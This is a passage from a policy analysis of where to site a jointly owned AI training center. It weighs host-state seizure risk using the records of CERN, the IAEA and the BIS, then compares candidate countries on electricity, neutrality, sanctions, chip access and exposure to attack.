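Arbitration would protect the owners better if the host deposited money with a bank in a third country, which the panel could award to the owners after a breach. The deposit would give them some extra protection when there is no crisis, but no small country would deposit enough to outweigh the host's gain in the earlier crisis example.

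The exit clause should give the owners a year or two of notice. When the World Court considered moving a World Health Organization office out of Egypt in 1980, it found that the organization and the host had to consult each other and allow a reasonable time for the move. Israel's laws against UNRWA took effect about three months after parliament passed them. The owners of an AI center might remove the chips in three months, but they could not build a new site for them in that time.

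Immunity should last until the owners confirm in writing that they have removed everything, even if no one works at the data center anymore. The owners should also keep guards and a few engineers there until the last server leaves, because the Houthis took UN equipment from offices that no longer had staff.

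## What CERN, the IAEA and the Bank for International Settlements show

No host state is publicly known to have seized anything from CERN, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The youngest of them, the IAEA, is almost 70 years old. People who want a jointly held AI center in a neutral country can cite this record, but its relevance depends on what each organization kept on its host's territory and what the host could have done with it.

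### CERN in Switzerland and France

In October 1952 the council planning the new European physics laboratory met in Amsterdam and chose Geneva over Danish, Dutch and French sites. Switzerland had made its offer first, according to Genève internationale's *CERN*, a history of the city's international organizations. CERN's *The Laboratory takes shape* attributes the choice to Geneva's central position in Europe, Switzerland's neutrality during the war and the international organizations already in the city. Nikhef (2024), the Dutch institute for particle physics, still thinks the Dutch site, near Arnhem, had a serious chance.

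Geneva's voters approved the laboratory in June 1953 by 16,539 votes to 7,332, according to CERN's *Where to build?*. Nearly a third voted against it, and an AI center would probably divide a city more than a physics laboratory did. But a later government would find it harder to disown a site that its voters had accepted.

CERN has a separate agreement with each host. It signed one with Switzerland in 1955 and one with France in 1965, which was revised in 1972, according to the treaty text on the Dutch government website Overheid.nl (2007). The protocol on CERN's privileges and immunities makes its grounds, buildings and premises inviolable (Officiële Bekendmakingen, *Protocol inzake de voorrechten en immuniteiten*). CERN also has leases with both governments, which its legal service lists. In return, CERN has to work with its hosts to avoid any harm to their security, according to a paper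 asking its council to approve a joint agreement on radiation (CERN, 2010).

CERN's main accelerator is a ring 27 km around, mostly under French soil. Neither host country could run the ring with only its own part, so a seizure by either would stop the machine for both. A data center built across a border would not give its owners the same protection. Either host could interrupt a training run that used the whole site, but each half would still be a working data center.

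A host would also learn very little by seizing CERN, because its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. The accelerators are useful only to the thousands of physicists who come to work on them, and CERN already has much of its data analyzed on computers in other countries.

Russia was an observer at CERN rather than a member, but hundreds of physicists from its institutes worked with the laboratory, and those institutes had built magnets and detector parts for the accelerator. After the invasion of Ukraine, the member states voted to suspend Russia's observer status and to let the cooperation agreement lapse on 30 November 2024. The equipment stayed at CERN, and neither host had to use force. The founders of an AI center should therefore read the voting rules as closely as the host agreement, since a majority could shut one of them out of machines it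 had paid for.

Electricity has also been a problem for CERN, which uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours in a normal operating year, an average of nearly 150 MW. During Europe's energy shortage in autumn 2022, CERN ended that year's run two weeks early and planned to run its accelerators 20 percent less in 2023. A center with 500 MW of computing equipment would use four to five times as much electricity over a year. CERN also normally stops its accelerators in winter, when demand for power is highest, whereas the owners of an AI center would want to train all year.

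### The IAEA's offices in Vienna and uranium in Kazakhstan

Austria declared permanent neutrality in October 1955, a few months after the treaty that ended its occupation by the four wartime allies. Two years later, the first general conference of the IAEA chose Vienna as the agency's headquarters. The agency promotes civil nuclear power and inspects nuclear plants. Both the United States and the Soviet Union were members, so a neutral capital between their alliances suited them. The agency's headquarters agreement with Austria makes the premises inviolable.

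The IAEA's buildings in Vienna hold offices. Its laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside the city, test samples its inspectors collect, but they hold only very small amounts of uranium and plutonium. The most sensitive thing in Vienna is probably information about other countries' nuclear plants. Austria has no weapons program, and its voters rejected nuclear power in 1978. It could pass secrets to another government, but it would risk losing the agency, and the other organizations in Vienna might doubt that their own files were safe.

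The IAEA was designed to hold much more nuclear material. Its statute requires it to protect material in its possession against forcible seizure, and to spread bomb-usable material around so that no single country or region has a large amount. Governments never handed over stocks on that scale, so Austria's good record is weak evidence of how it would have treated a store of plutonium.

The agency does own a stock of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in the east of the country. It is a last resort for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel anywhere else (The Astana Times, *IAEA LEU Bank completes second shipment of low enriched uranium*). It opened in October 2019, according to the Central Asian news agency AKIpress (2019). NS Energy puts the cost at $150 million, including the first ten years of operation. The money came from the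 United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway, Kazakhstan and an American nonprofit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

The IAEA's board approved the nuclear fuel bank in December 2010 and Kazakhstan offered a site the following July, according to the IAEA. The two sides signed the host agreement only in August 2015. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* reports that they also signed a technical agreement, and that the agency signed a contract with the plant. The IAEA owns and controls the uranium, while Kazakhstan operates the store under its own safety and security rules (AsiaNews, 2015). The host's employees therefore work beside the uranium every day, as Cineca's do beside the Leonardo supercomputer.

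Low-enriched uranium is usually 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, so the 90 tonnes in Kazakhstan contain about 2.7 to 4.5 tonnes of it. The IAEA treats 25 kg as roughly what a state needs for one bomb, so on paper the stock could supply a hundred or more. But Kazakhstan would first have to enrich the uranium much further, and it has no enrichment plant. The stock resembles encrypted weights in that the host can't use it this way without a capability it lacks. If Kazakhstan built an enrichment plant, the stock would become much more valuable to it, even if the host agreement stayed the same.

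Kazakhstan also mines more uranium than any other country, and its energy minister said in 2015 that the Ulba plant already stored 800 tonnes of uranium materials, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan, IAEA Sign Milestone Agreements for Kazakhstan to Host LEU Bank*. Seizing the agency's stock would have added about 11 percent to that amount.

In 1994 Kazakhstan let the United States fly out about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium that the Soviet Union had left at the Ulba plant, and received compensation for it. This is the best evidence from any of these hosts that a government may give up material with military value. But Kazakhstan was at peace, and as a new state it needed foreign aid and recognition more than a bomb.

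Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA also needed its neighbors' permission to move the uranium. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Russia signed a transit agreement in June 2015 and that China later signed a similar one. In January 2022, Russian-led troops entered Kazakhstan for about two weeks to help its president put down unrest. Nobody is known to have touched the uranium. The following month, Russia invaded Ukraine, which made the Russian route much less dependable.

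No country is known to have drawn on the reserve so far. Uranium has come in under the transit agreements, but no one has yet had to use them to get it out during a crisis. Owners of an AI center in a landlocked country would depend on similar agreements to remove their chips by road, and would need permission from neighboring countries to fly them out.

### The BIS and gold in other countries' vaults

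Governments and central banks set up the BIS in 1930, chiefly to handle Germany's First World War reparations. After failing to agree on London, Brussels or Amsterdam, they chose Switzerland because it was neutral and less open to pressure from any large power, and Basel had good railway connections. *International Bank* (Evening Post, 1929), a short item in a New Zealand newspaper, announced the seat in Basel and the bank's protection from confiscation together, so the immunity was part of the agreement from the start.

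In the *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930), Switzerland agreed that the bank's property and all deposits entrusted to it are immune "in time of peace and in time of war" from expropriation, requisition, seizure, confiscation and any ban on moving gold. Switzerland also promised the six other governments that it would not change the charter without their agreement, a promise that owners of an AI center would also want from their host country. The bank's statutes prevail over any later Swiss law that conflicts with them.

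In 1936 the governments agreed on a further protocol, reproduced in the BIS's *Basic Texts* (2019), which extends the immunity to property that other institutions hold for the bank's account. The bank needed this because it kept its gold with central banks elsewhere. According to the BIS's *Introductory note on the Bank for International Settlements, 1930-1945* (1997), it had no facilities of its own in Basel for storing gold, and still had none when the note was published. Swiss police could have seized account books from the offices, but only the country where the gold was stored could have taken the gold. In 1939 some of it was in London.

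### London, 1939

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Six days later, the BIS asked the Bank of England to move about £5.6 million of gold from one BIS account to another. According to the Bank of England's own history of the war years, its officials were fairly sure the first account was held for the Czechoslovak central bank and believed the second was held for the German central bank. They moved the gold the same day. Within ten days, about £4 million of it had gone to the Belgian and Dutch central banks and the rest had been sold in London.

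The governor of the Bank of France proposed a joint protest to the president of the BIS. Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, refused because he thought it wrong to put political pressure on the BIS. In June the British finance minister told Parliament that the agreements of 1930 and 1936 prevented the government from stopping the transfer, by legislation or otherwise. According to the BIS's history page, it later emerged that the Czechoslovak bank had given the order under duress.

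The immunity worked as intended, but by protecting the bank's instructions from the host, it helped Germany take the gold. Something similar could happen to an AI center if an invader forced a founding government to use its key share. The order would look genuine, and a host bound by treaty not to interfere might have no right to block it. Under MacAskill's rule, the invader would still need five other founders, whereas before 1939 one central bank could give the order alone.

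Britain's position lasted less than six months. On 4 September, the day after Britain declared war on Germany, Norman wrote to the Treasury objecting to a proposal to stop observing the bank's full immunities in wartime. He said it contradicted the protocol Britain had ratified in 1937, would surprise neutral states and would be used in enemy propaganda. The government went ahead and ordered the Bank of England to consult the Treasury before carrying out any BIS instruction, and not to carry out any that might benefit the enemy. Neutral countries could still have their gold once the Treasury was satisfied that it was theirs.

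In October, Britain also agreed to a French request that the two countries' directors at the BIS try to stop further transfers of Czechoslovak gold held in Amsterdam and Bern. The French had argued that "the state of war overrides political considerations". Britain froze whatever could help Germany, but did not take the gold for itself. It imposed the freeze despite a clause that promised immunity in time of war and the governor's warning about the damage to its reputation.

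### Basel during the war and afterwards

In December 1939 the BIS told its members that it would do nothing that either side in the war could fairly object to. For example, it would not make payments for a country on the market of that country's enemy. From May to October 1940 it was based in a hotel in Château-d'Oex, away from the German and French borders, in line with Swiss plans to evacuate the frontier.

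Central banks trusted distance from the war more than the BIS's legal immunity. Between October 1938 and June 1940, the BIS shipped about 130 tonnes of gold to New York for eight countries, including Switzerland, its neutral host.

Switzerland did not interfere with the BIS, but both sides in the war also wanted the bank to survive. According to the Bank of England's history, the German and Italian central banks valued it as a place to negotiate after the war, and British officials wanted to keep their seat there. The BIS lost much goodwill by staying neutral. Germany paid it interest mostly in gold, and 3.7 tonnes of that gold turned out to have come from the Belgian and Dutch central banks. The BIS returned that amount in 1948. In 1944, the international conference at Bretton Woods had called for the bank's abolition, which European central bankers prevented. An AI center that kept serving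 every owner during a war between them could expect similar hostility.

The 1987 headquarters agreement between Switzerland and the BIS is closer to what an AI center needs than the UN's convention is. It protects "any data media" that the bank owns or holds, at all times and in all places. Couriers may carry such media under diplomatic protection, and the bank may use codes. Swiss employees on an agreed list are exempt from military service. Without such an exemption, a host could empty a site by calling up its engineers. Either side can leave the agreement with two years' notice.

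Article 25 of Switzerland's agreement with the Bank for International Settlements preserves the country's right to take "all appropriate safeguards" for its own security. Switzerland must contact the bank as promptly as circumstances permit so that the two can decide on measures together. This exception is modest for a bank, but at an AI center it could cover nearly everything the owners fear, since a government could easily describe control of the most capable AI in the country as a matter of national security. The owners should try to restrict the exception to named dangers, such as a fire or an armed attack on the site, and expect the host to resist.

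### Argentina's creditors

Argentina stopped paying its debts in 2001. Letters Blogatory's *Cases of the Day* reports that in the autumn of 2005 its central bank began moving more than $2 billion from New York to the BIS, partly to keep it from creditors. Two investment funds with American court judgments against Argentina then sought to collect the money in Basel. In November 2009 a local judge ordered the seizure of Argentine deposits at the BIS to cover claims of just over 1 billion Swiss francs.

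The BIS protested, and the Swiss foreign ministry confirmed to the local authorities that the deposits were immune. The authorities declared the orders void in April 2010, and the Federal Supreme Court agreed on 12 July (ruling in the legal database Omnilex, 2010). The funds had argued that Argentina was abusing the immunity to hide its money. The court answered that an international organization would no longer be independent if national judges could decide when it was abusing its immunity. The BIS and Switzerland had to settle such questions between themselves, by arbitration if necessary. The funds later tried to make the foreign ministry press the BIS for its consent, and lost again (separate ruling, also on Omnilex).

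The orders were void within six months, whereas Venezuela is still waiting for its gold in London. The case is strong evidence that a host agreement protects property from private creditors and local judges. But the Swiss government did not want to take Argentina's money itself, so the case did not test the treaty against the host's own interests.

Members can also lose access without any action by the host. In March 2022 the BIS suspended the Russian central bank from its services and meetings, shortly after CERN's members suspended Russia's observer status.

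### What did the protecting?

Neutrality helped the founders agree on Geneva, Vienna and Basel, but it cannot explain why hosts refrain from seizure. France belongs to NATO and Kazakhstan to a military alliance led by Russia, and neither has seized what it hosts. Neutrality does make the host less likely to be at war with one of the owners, as Britain was with Germany in 1939. This is an advantage because the risk of seizure is greatest during such a war.

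Immunity was most clearly effective against Argentina's creditors, who would otherwise probably have tied up the deposits for years. It failed in London because the government that had promised it chose to break its promise, and nobody could force it to comply.

The hosts' concern for their reputations is harder to judge. Switzerland and Austria both host many organizations, and a raid on one would alarm the others, so each has more to lose than a country with a single foreign site. The Swiss foreign ministry's help in the Argentine case suggests that it takes this risk seriously. In 1939 the governor of Britain's central bank made the argument about reputation to the British government but did not persuade it.

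In every case, the host had little to gain from a seizure. CERN publishes its results, the IAEA keeps only small samples near Vienna, the uranium at Ulba is of little use without an enrichment plant, and the BIS had no gold in Basel. The hosts' restraint therefore doesn't show whether the other protections would have been enough on their own.

### How much the record proves

Defenders of shared sites can reasonably reply that decades without a seizure are still evidence. If each host is counted separately, CERN has had 72 years in Switzerland and 61 in France, the IAEA 69 in Austria and 7 in Kazakhstan, and the BIS 96 in Switzerland. These total 305 years and include a world war, the Cold War and the breakup of the Soviet Union. Defenders can add that the organizations chose these hosts carefully, and that the owners of an AI center would do the same.

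The two rates of seizure estimated earlier for foreign property in developing countries were about 1.1 percent and a quarter of 1 percent a year. At the higher rate, the chance of 305 years without a seizure would be only about 3 percent, so these hosts were very probably safer than that. At the lower rate, the chance would be 47 percent. The record therefore fits the lower rate quite well, which means a risk of about 1 percent over a chip's five-year life, but it cannot show that the risk is any smaller.

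This calculation treats every year alike, but a quiet year in the 1970s is weak evidence of what a host would do with a valuable site in a war. Of the three organizations, only the BIS has been through a world war. Even if all six years from 1939 to 1945 counted in full as evidence of Swiss restraint, a risk of seizure as high as 39 percent a year would have had a 5 percent chance of producing no seizure. Those years should count for less, because the BIS had nothing in Basel worth seizing.

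The experience of Geneva, Vienna and Basel suggests that a stable country with a good agreement will leave a site alone when it has little to gain, as in the quiet year of the earlier worked example. That experience is much less useful for the crisis, because no building in those cities has offered its host anything like the advantage at stake then.

The gold held in wartime London is the closest precedent, though less was at stake than might be with an AI center. The gold could pay for German imports but could not decide the war. Britain still suspended an immunity it had defended in Parliament three months earlier, when all it had to gain was keeping the gold from Germany. A host at war could be expected to do at least as much to an AI center partly owned by one of its enemies.

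The BIS made its seat in Basel an unattractive target by having no vault there, which kept its valuables out of the host's reach. The data center's owners could also limit what the host can seize. They could run the organization from a neutral city, with its staff, records and meetings there. Encryption would protect the weights in much the same way as the lack of a vault protected the BIS's valuables, but the chips have to be at the site to be of any use, so the host could still seize them.

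## Choosing the country

Owners cannot keep the chips out of the host's reach, so they need a host that has little reason to take them, can keep others away from them, and can power them. Six tests cover these points, and the owners can apply each one using figures or public records.

1. Divide the site's yearly electricity use by the country's. A share above 10 percent is a warning. Ireland's regulator tightened its rules on new data center connections in November 2021, when the centers were using about 14 percent of the country's metered electricity.
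2. Look up whether a constitution or treaty makes the country neutral, whether it belongs to a military alliance and whether it hosts foreign troops. Then list the sanctions it has adopted without a decision of the UN Security Council.
3. Find the stronger state that buys most of the country's exports or defends it, and the last time the government gave way to that state on something it cared about.
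4. Count the seizures, freezes and unpaid arbitration awards of the past 30 years, and note how long the courts took.
5. Establish which governments could stop deliveries of chips, software updates or the operating company's work, and how long the site would run without them.
6. Measure the distance to the nearest government that might fire on the host or on one of the owners, and check what it has hit before.

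Owners should check electricity and exposure to attack first, because a country that fails on either is unsuitable even if its government is honest. Brookings notes that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a site's physical safety. Every candidate falls short on chips and operators to some degree, so that test can only rank them. Before judging a country's neutrality, the owners should decide which of them is most likely to end up at war or under sanctions, because a country can be neutral in one conflict and take sides in another.

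### A gigawatt in a small country

A site that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity (1 GW × 8,760 hours). The table compares this with rounded recent figures for national consumption. The last column gives the largest total power draw a site could have without exceeding 10 percent of the country's consumption.

| Country | Yearly consumption (TWh) | Share taken by a 1 GW site | Largest site at 10 percent (MW) |
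|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 138 | 6% | 1,580 |
| Austria | 70 | 13% | 800 |
| Switzerland | 57 | 15% | 650 |
| Singapore | 56 | 16% | 640 |
| Iceland | 19 | 46% | 220 |

A site with 1 GW of computing equipment would use 10.5 to 13.1 TWh of electricity a year, including cooling and other losses, or 18 to 23 percent of Swiss consumption. Colossus 2 is already larger than such a site.

Norway is the only candidate that passes. Its net electricity exports in 2023 and 2024 were well over 8.76 TWh, so a large site could in principle use power that now goes abroad. But Norway's output depends on rain and snow, and many Norwegians already blame exports for high prices. A dispute over EU energy rules broke up the governing coalition in January 2025.

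Switzerland usually exports electricity in summer and imports it in winter, while a training site needs the same amount in both seasons. The country will also lose about 6 TWh a year if the two Beznau reactors close in 2032 and 2033, as their owner plans. The owners of an AI center could build their own gas plant, as SpaceXAI did for Colossus 2. At 55 percent efficiency, a 1 GW plant would burn about 16 TWh of gas a year, roughly half as much as all of Switzerland uses.

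Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022. In 2024 its government offered the whole industry at least 300 MW of extra capacity, less than a third of the gigawatt this site would need. In Iceland, aluminium smelters use about two-thirds of the electricity, so the site would probably fit only if smelters closed.

A large site can also harm a small grid by stopping suddenly. *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* (Heyes, 2026) describes how several data centers in Virginia disconnected at the same moment in March 2025, forcing grid operators to cut generation quickly. Iceland's grid is not connected to any other country's, and its average load is only about 2.2 GW. If the owners used a kill switch on a 1 GW site there, nearly half of that load would disappear at once, and the island could lose power. The owners could make the machines stop in stages, but the government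 would still have a good reason to refuse a switch that foreigners control.

Heyes lists other physical conditions, including water or another means of cooling, fast fiber-optic links, and open land with a low risk of natural disasters. These matter more for choosing a site within a country than for choosing the country, since most of the candidates have at least one suitable place.

### Switzerland

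Other governments have recognized Swiss neutrality since 1815, but the law of neutrality covers wars and leaves the Swiss government free to decide whether to impose sanctions. On 28 February 2022 the government adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia. It did so after a brief hesitation and under international pressure, according to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative*. Switzerland then froze more than 7 billion francs belonging to sanctioned Russians.

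Opponents of that decision forced a national vote on 27 September 2026. Their proposal would have written "eternal and armed" neutrality into the constitution, kept Switzerland out of military alliances and allowed only sanctions that the UN had approved. Early results showed 69 percent against, according to *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin* in The Straits Times. A political scientist at the University of Bern told the newspaper that Swiss voters like neutrality but approve of how the government applies it.

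Under the proposal, Switzerland could never have sanctioned the United States, China or Russia, since each can veto UN sanctions. As things stand, Switzerland would probably consider adopting any EU sanctions against an owner of a Swiss AI center. This risk is small for MacAskill's nine founders, all allies or close partners of the United States. It would be one of the main objections to a Swiss site for a project that included China, or one that sold shares to investors from rival states, as Bostrom proposes.

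The law of neutrality creates a different problem if an owner goes to war. In Swissinfo's *Zwischen den USA und China*, Marco Roscini, a professor of international law, says that if the United States and China went to war, Switzerland would have to take concrete steps to stop either side from using computers on Swiss soil for operations against the other. A neutral government could therefore be legally required to interfere with the center during the kind of crisis the owners chose a neutral country to guard against.

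The extent of this duty is unsettled. The Hague Convention of 1907 forbids a country at war to use its own military communications station on neutral land. It does not require the neutral state to cut off public telegraph and telephone lines, as long as both sides get the same treatment. A data center that served the public might be treated like the public lines, and one used to plan air strikes like the military station. The Swiss government's security policy office says it remains partly unclear how these rules apply to new technology. The owners could reduce the risk by having the host agreement bar military work at the site, though some founders might then lose interest in the project.

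Swiss export law could also restrict the center in peacetime. Swissinfo's *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword* reports that the country's rules on technology with both civilian and military uses cover AI, and that some defense companies have moved away because of Swiss restrictions or because they were losing customers. If those rules applied to model weights, the center might need a Swiss license to send a finished model to its founders. The host agreement should explicitly exempt such transfers.

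Switzerland has a mixed record of resisting pressure from stronger states. When the United States threatened in 2009 to prosecute the bank UBS for helping Americans evade tax, the Swiss regulator ordered UBS to hand over the files of a few hundred clients before the courts could rule on their appeals. Bank secrecy had been a Swiss selling point for decades, much as neutrality is for a data center. In August 2025 the United States put a 39 percent tariff on Swiss goods, which it agreed that November to lower to 15 percent in return for trade concessions and promises of investment. The United States buys nearly a fifth of Swiss goods exports, so a demand from Washington about an AI site would be hard to refuse.

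Switzerland has few disputes over foreign property, but one is recent and large. During the rescue of Credit Suisse in March 2023, the regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of the bank's bonds, many of them held by foreign investors. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the order lacked a sufficient legal basis, and the regulator appealed. The courts were independent enough to rule against the state, but the ruling took two and a half years, half the useful life of an AI chip.

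In July 2025 Proton, a Geneva company that sells encrypted email and storage, chose to place its AI servers abroad because of proposed changes to Swiss surveillance law, according to Swissinfo's *Proton does not trust Switzerland to host its AI servers* (2025). The changes would make large internet platforms keep data and cooperate with investigators much as telephone companies do. Proton's AI assistant now runs from Germany, and the company is building more sites in Norway, according to F-NEWS's *Ende der Anonymität*. By September 2026 Proton had also halted plans to invest in more infrastructure in Switzerland (Swissinfo's *Switzerland juggles fighting crime against threat to tech-privacy industry*).

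Proton sells privacy, so it has a commercial interest in opposing the plan, and a treaty could exempt a joint center from such rules. The episode is still useful to the owners because the government proposed the change as an ordinance, which needs no vote in parliament and no referendum, so Swiss direct democracy would not have protected Proton. The company also moved its machines to two NATO members, which suggests that it valued predictable surveillance law more than neutrality.

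Swiss dependence on foreign technology became obvious in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published a rule on exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen countries would have faced no limit, but Switzerland could have bought only about 16,500 top chips between 2025 and 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, already used 10,752. A special status with strict security conditions could have raised the limit to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

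All eight of MacAskill's founders other than the United States were among the 18 exempt countries, but Switzerland, Austria and Singapore were not. If a later US administration revived the rule, buying chips for a center on neutral ground would be much harder than for one on a founder's territory.

Switzerland depends on Chinese as well as American technology. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, told Swissinfo that Huawei's telecommunications equipment is competitive on cost and can be especially hard to replace. He calls complete technological independence a utopia. The Swiss army and other public bodies have decided against software from the American company Palantir, partly because of concerns about sovereignty.

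Switzerland's greatest strength in AI is its people. It had more than 110 AI researchers and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants in 2025, the most in the world, and Google has its largest engineering center outside the United States in Zurich. The owners could hire good staff locally, but the Swiss government would need the same people to run the site if it seized it.

Switzerland would suit a center of up to about 650 MW whose owners were unlikely to fight one another and did no military work there. It already hosts CERN and the BIS, and that experience would help with drafting the treaty.

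### Other candidates

| Candidate | Electricity (share for 1 GW) | Neutrality | Pressure from a stronger state | Foreign property | Chips | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 13% | Neutral by constitutional law since 1955, but applies EU sanctions | Must follow EU law; Germany is by far its largest customer | Freezes under EU sanctions | Not exempt in the 2025 rule | Low: NATO members or neutral states on every side |
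| Nordic countries | 6% in Norway, 46% in Iceland | None; all five are in NATO | Rely on the United States for defense | Strong courts; Finland seized Russian state property in 2024 for a Ukrainian creditor | All exempt in 2025 except Iceland | Finland and Norway border Russia |
| Singapore | 16% | None in law; sanctioned Russia in 2022 without a UN decision | Hosts American ships and aircraft; China is a leading trade partner | Very good with investors | Not exempt in 2025 | Low in peacetime; close to the South China Sea |
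| Gulf states | About 5% in the United Arab Emirates | None; several host American forces | Rely on the United States for chips and defense | Took over foreign oil companies in the 1970s, mostly by negotiated purchase | American licenses | High: Iranian strikes in 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | About 7%, but the country runs short at peak times | None; in a Russian-led alliance, though it has not joined sanctions on Russia | Exports most of its oil through Russia | Took over a Moldovan investor's oil business in 2010 and lost the arbitration | American licenses | Borders Russia and China |

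Austria has the clearest legal commitment to neutrality, since its constitution forbids it to join military alliances or allow foreign bases. It also has the least freedom over sanctions, because it must apply those the EU adopts, while Switzerland can decide whether to. Austrian neutrality therefore doesn't assure an owner from outside the EU that its property won't be frozen.

The Nordic countries would be the natural choice for owners who already trust one another. The founders in MacAskill's proposal are unlikely to go to war with one another, so they gain little from a host that is neutral between them. They have more to fear from a common enemy, and a host in NATO has allies who must help defend it. Norway also has the electricity. But within the group, the founders mainly fear the United States, and a Norwegian government that depends on American protection might find it hard to refuse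 a request from Washington to hand over the site.

Kazakhstan has a good record with the IAEA's uranium but a worse one with companies. The Moldovan oil investor Anatolie Stati won an arbitration award of about $500 million against Kazakhstan in 2013, then spent a decade trying to seize Kazakh property through foreign courts before the two sides settled in 2024. An AI center would be closer in value to Stati's oil business than to the uranium. Kazakhstan is also short of electricity and imports some of it from Russia, which gives Russia a direct way to apply pressure.

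Singapore is unsuitable mainly because it is small. It has a good record with investors, but the island has no room for a site far from its port, airports or homes. Its power stations also run almost entirely on imported gas, so an attacker or a blockade could shut down the data center by cutting off its power.

### Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers

The Gulf governments offered land, capital, cheap energy and fast permits, and for several years this approach seemed to work. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that the Emirates gained the same access to top American chips as European countries. The Emirates planned a campus near Abu Dhabi that would draw 5 GW.

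In the first days of March 2026, just after the war with Iran began on 28 February, drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the Emirates, and a drone landed near a third in Bahrain (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*, Associated Press). Reuters called the strike in the Emirates the first military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data center (*Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, also published by Zawya). The authorities then had to cut power to a cluster of the centers because of a fire. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence work.

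Amazon had built each of its regions with at least three separate zones, all within 100 km of one another, so that the others could take over if one failed. In Bahrain, attacks damaged one zone in March and a second in April, and the whole region went down. On 15 September Amazon said it could not restore its Bahrain network or one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026). It promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved, since Amazon had begun advising them to leave after the first strike (The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*).

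Iran also claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). The claim is unconfirmed, and Amazon said in September that it lost its Bahrain region in March and April.

Neither host government had quarreled with Amazon. The sites became targets because an American company owned them and the hosts had let in American forces. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later threatened Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia by name. A jointly held center in which the United States had 52 percent of the votes would attract the same enemies anywhere within their range. Each additional owner would add to the risk by bringing its own adversaries.

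Guards and fences would not have helped. Brookings notes that reinforced buildings, underground sites and air defenses are expensive and may fail against sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. Hindustan Times puts the cost of AI capacity without such protection at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, higher than Epoch AI's $38 billion. The Emirates are considering underground and dispersed sites for their big campus. OpenAI, its first intended tenant, had still not signed a lease in September.

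Despite the war, Amazon and Microsoft planned to open data centers in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2026, betting that it would end and that better defenses would cost less than starting again elsewhere. This may be sensible for a cloud service, which has to be near its customers. Training can happen anywhere with power, so the owners of a joint training site have less reason to accept the risk.

### Who controls machines on neutral soil

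A neutral government has authority over the building, but other governments may have more authority over the chips inside. The United States claims the right to control chips made at home and those made abroad with American technology, which together include almost all leading AI chips. Heyes notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the highest-performance chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, is effectively the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones. No neutral country can avoid the American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments by buying elsewhere, and buying Chinese chips would make it depend on China instead of the United States.

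A foreign government can also gain access to a data center through the company that runs it. States can claim authority over their own companies wherever they work, and both the United States and China have laws that make their companies hand over data held abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues measured how many data centers this might affect among 775 projects outside the United States, some of them only planned, worth $360 billion in all. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, they operated 27 percent of the projects and 56 percent of the value. Chinese companies operated 5 percent of the total value across all projects, probably an underestimate, and domestic companies operated 11 percent.

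The researchers found no operator for projects that made up 36 percent of the value, so the true American share could be anywhere from 48 percent, if American companies ran none of those projects, to 84 percent, if they ran all of them. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75 percent. These figures are only a first estimate, because the researchers used money as a stand-in for computing capacity and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf projects of 2025.

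Lawyers and some technology experts disagree about what American control of an operator means in practice. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American courts order a company to produce data it holds abroad. The Swiss law firm Bär & Karrer stresses in *Cloud Usage And Digital Sovereignty* (2026) that such an order requires a court, reasonable suspicion and a criminal case, so the law gives officials no general right to look through a company's data. But Matthias Stürmer, a professor in Bern, says in Swissinfo's *'Switzerland must not give in to the Big Tech narrative'* that the American government can access any document in Microsoft's cloud and "no longer follows the rules".

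The lawyers are right about ordinary government files, which rarely interest foreign prosecutors. Model weights are different, and the US government could interfere with them without a criminal case, by using export controls or sanctions to make an American operator stop work. In June 2026 it blocked all foreign nationals from Anthropic's most capable system, according to Swissinfo. A similar order to the operator of a joint center could lock out most of the founders' engineers without any action by the host government.

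The joint organization can avoid this by running the site itself, as the European weather center does in Bologna, and by hiring engineers from several founding countries. It would still be vulnerable through its chips. Owners could keep spare parts and a tested copy of all the software on site, which would keep the site running for months if deliveries stopped. European governments have tried for years to build alternatives to American cloud companies, but Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) predicts that their dependence will last.

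In the fifth test, the operator's nationality is the part that owners can change. A site in Vienna run by an American operator could be more exposed to Washington than a site in Norway that the founders run themselves.

### Ships and satellites

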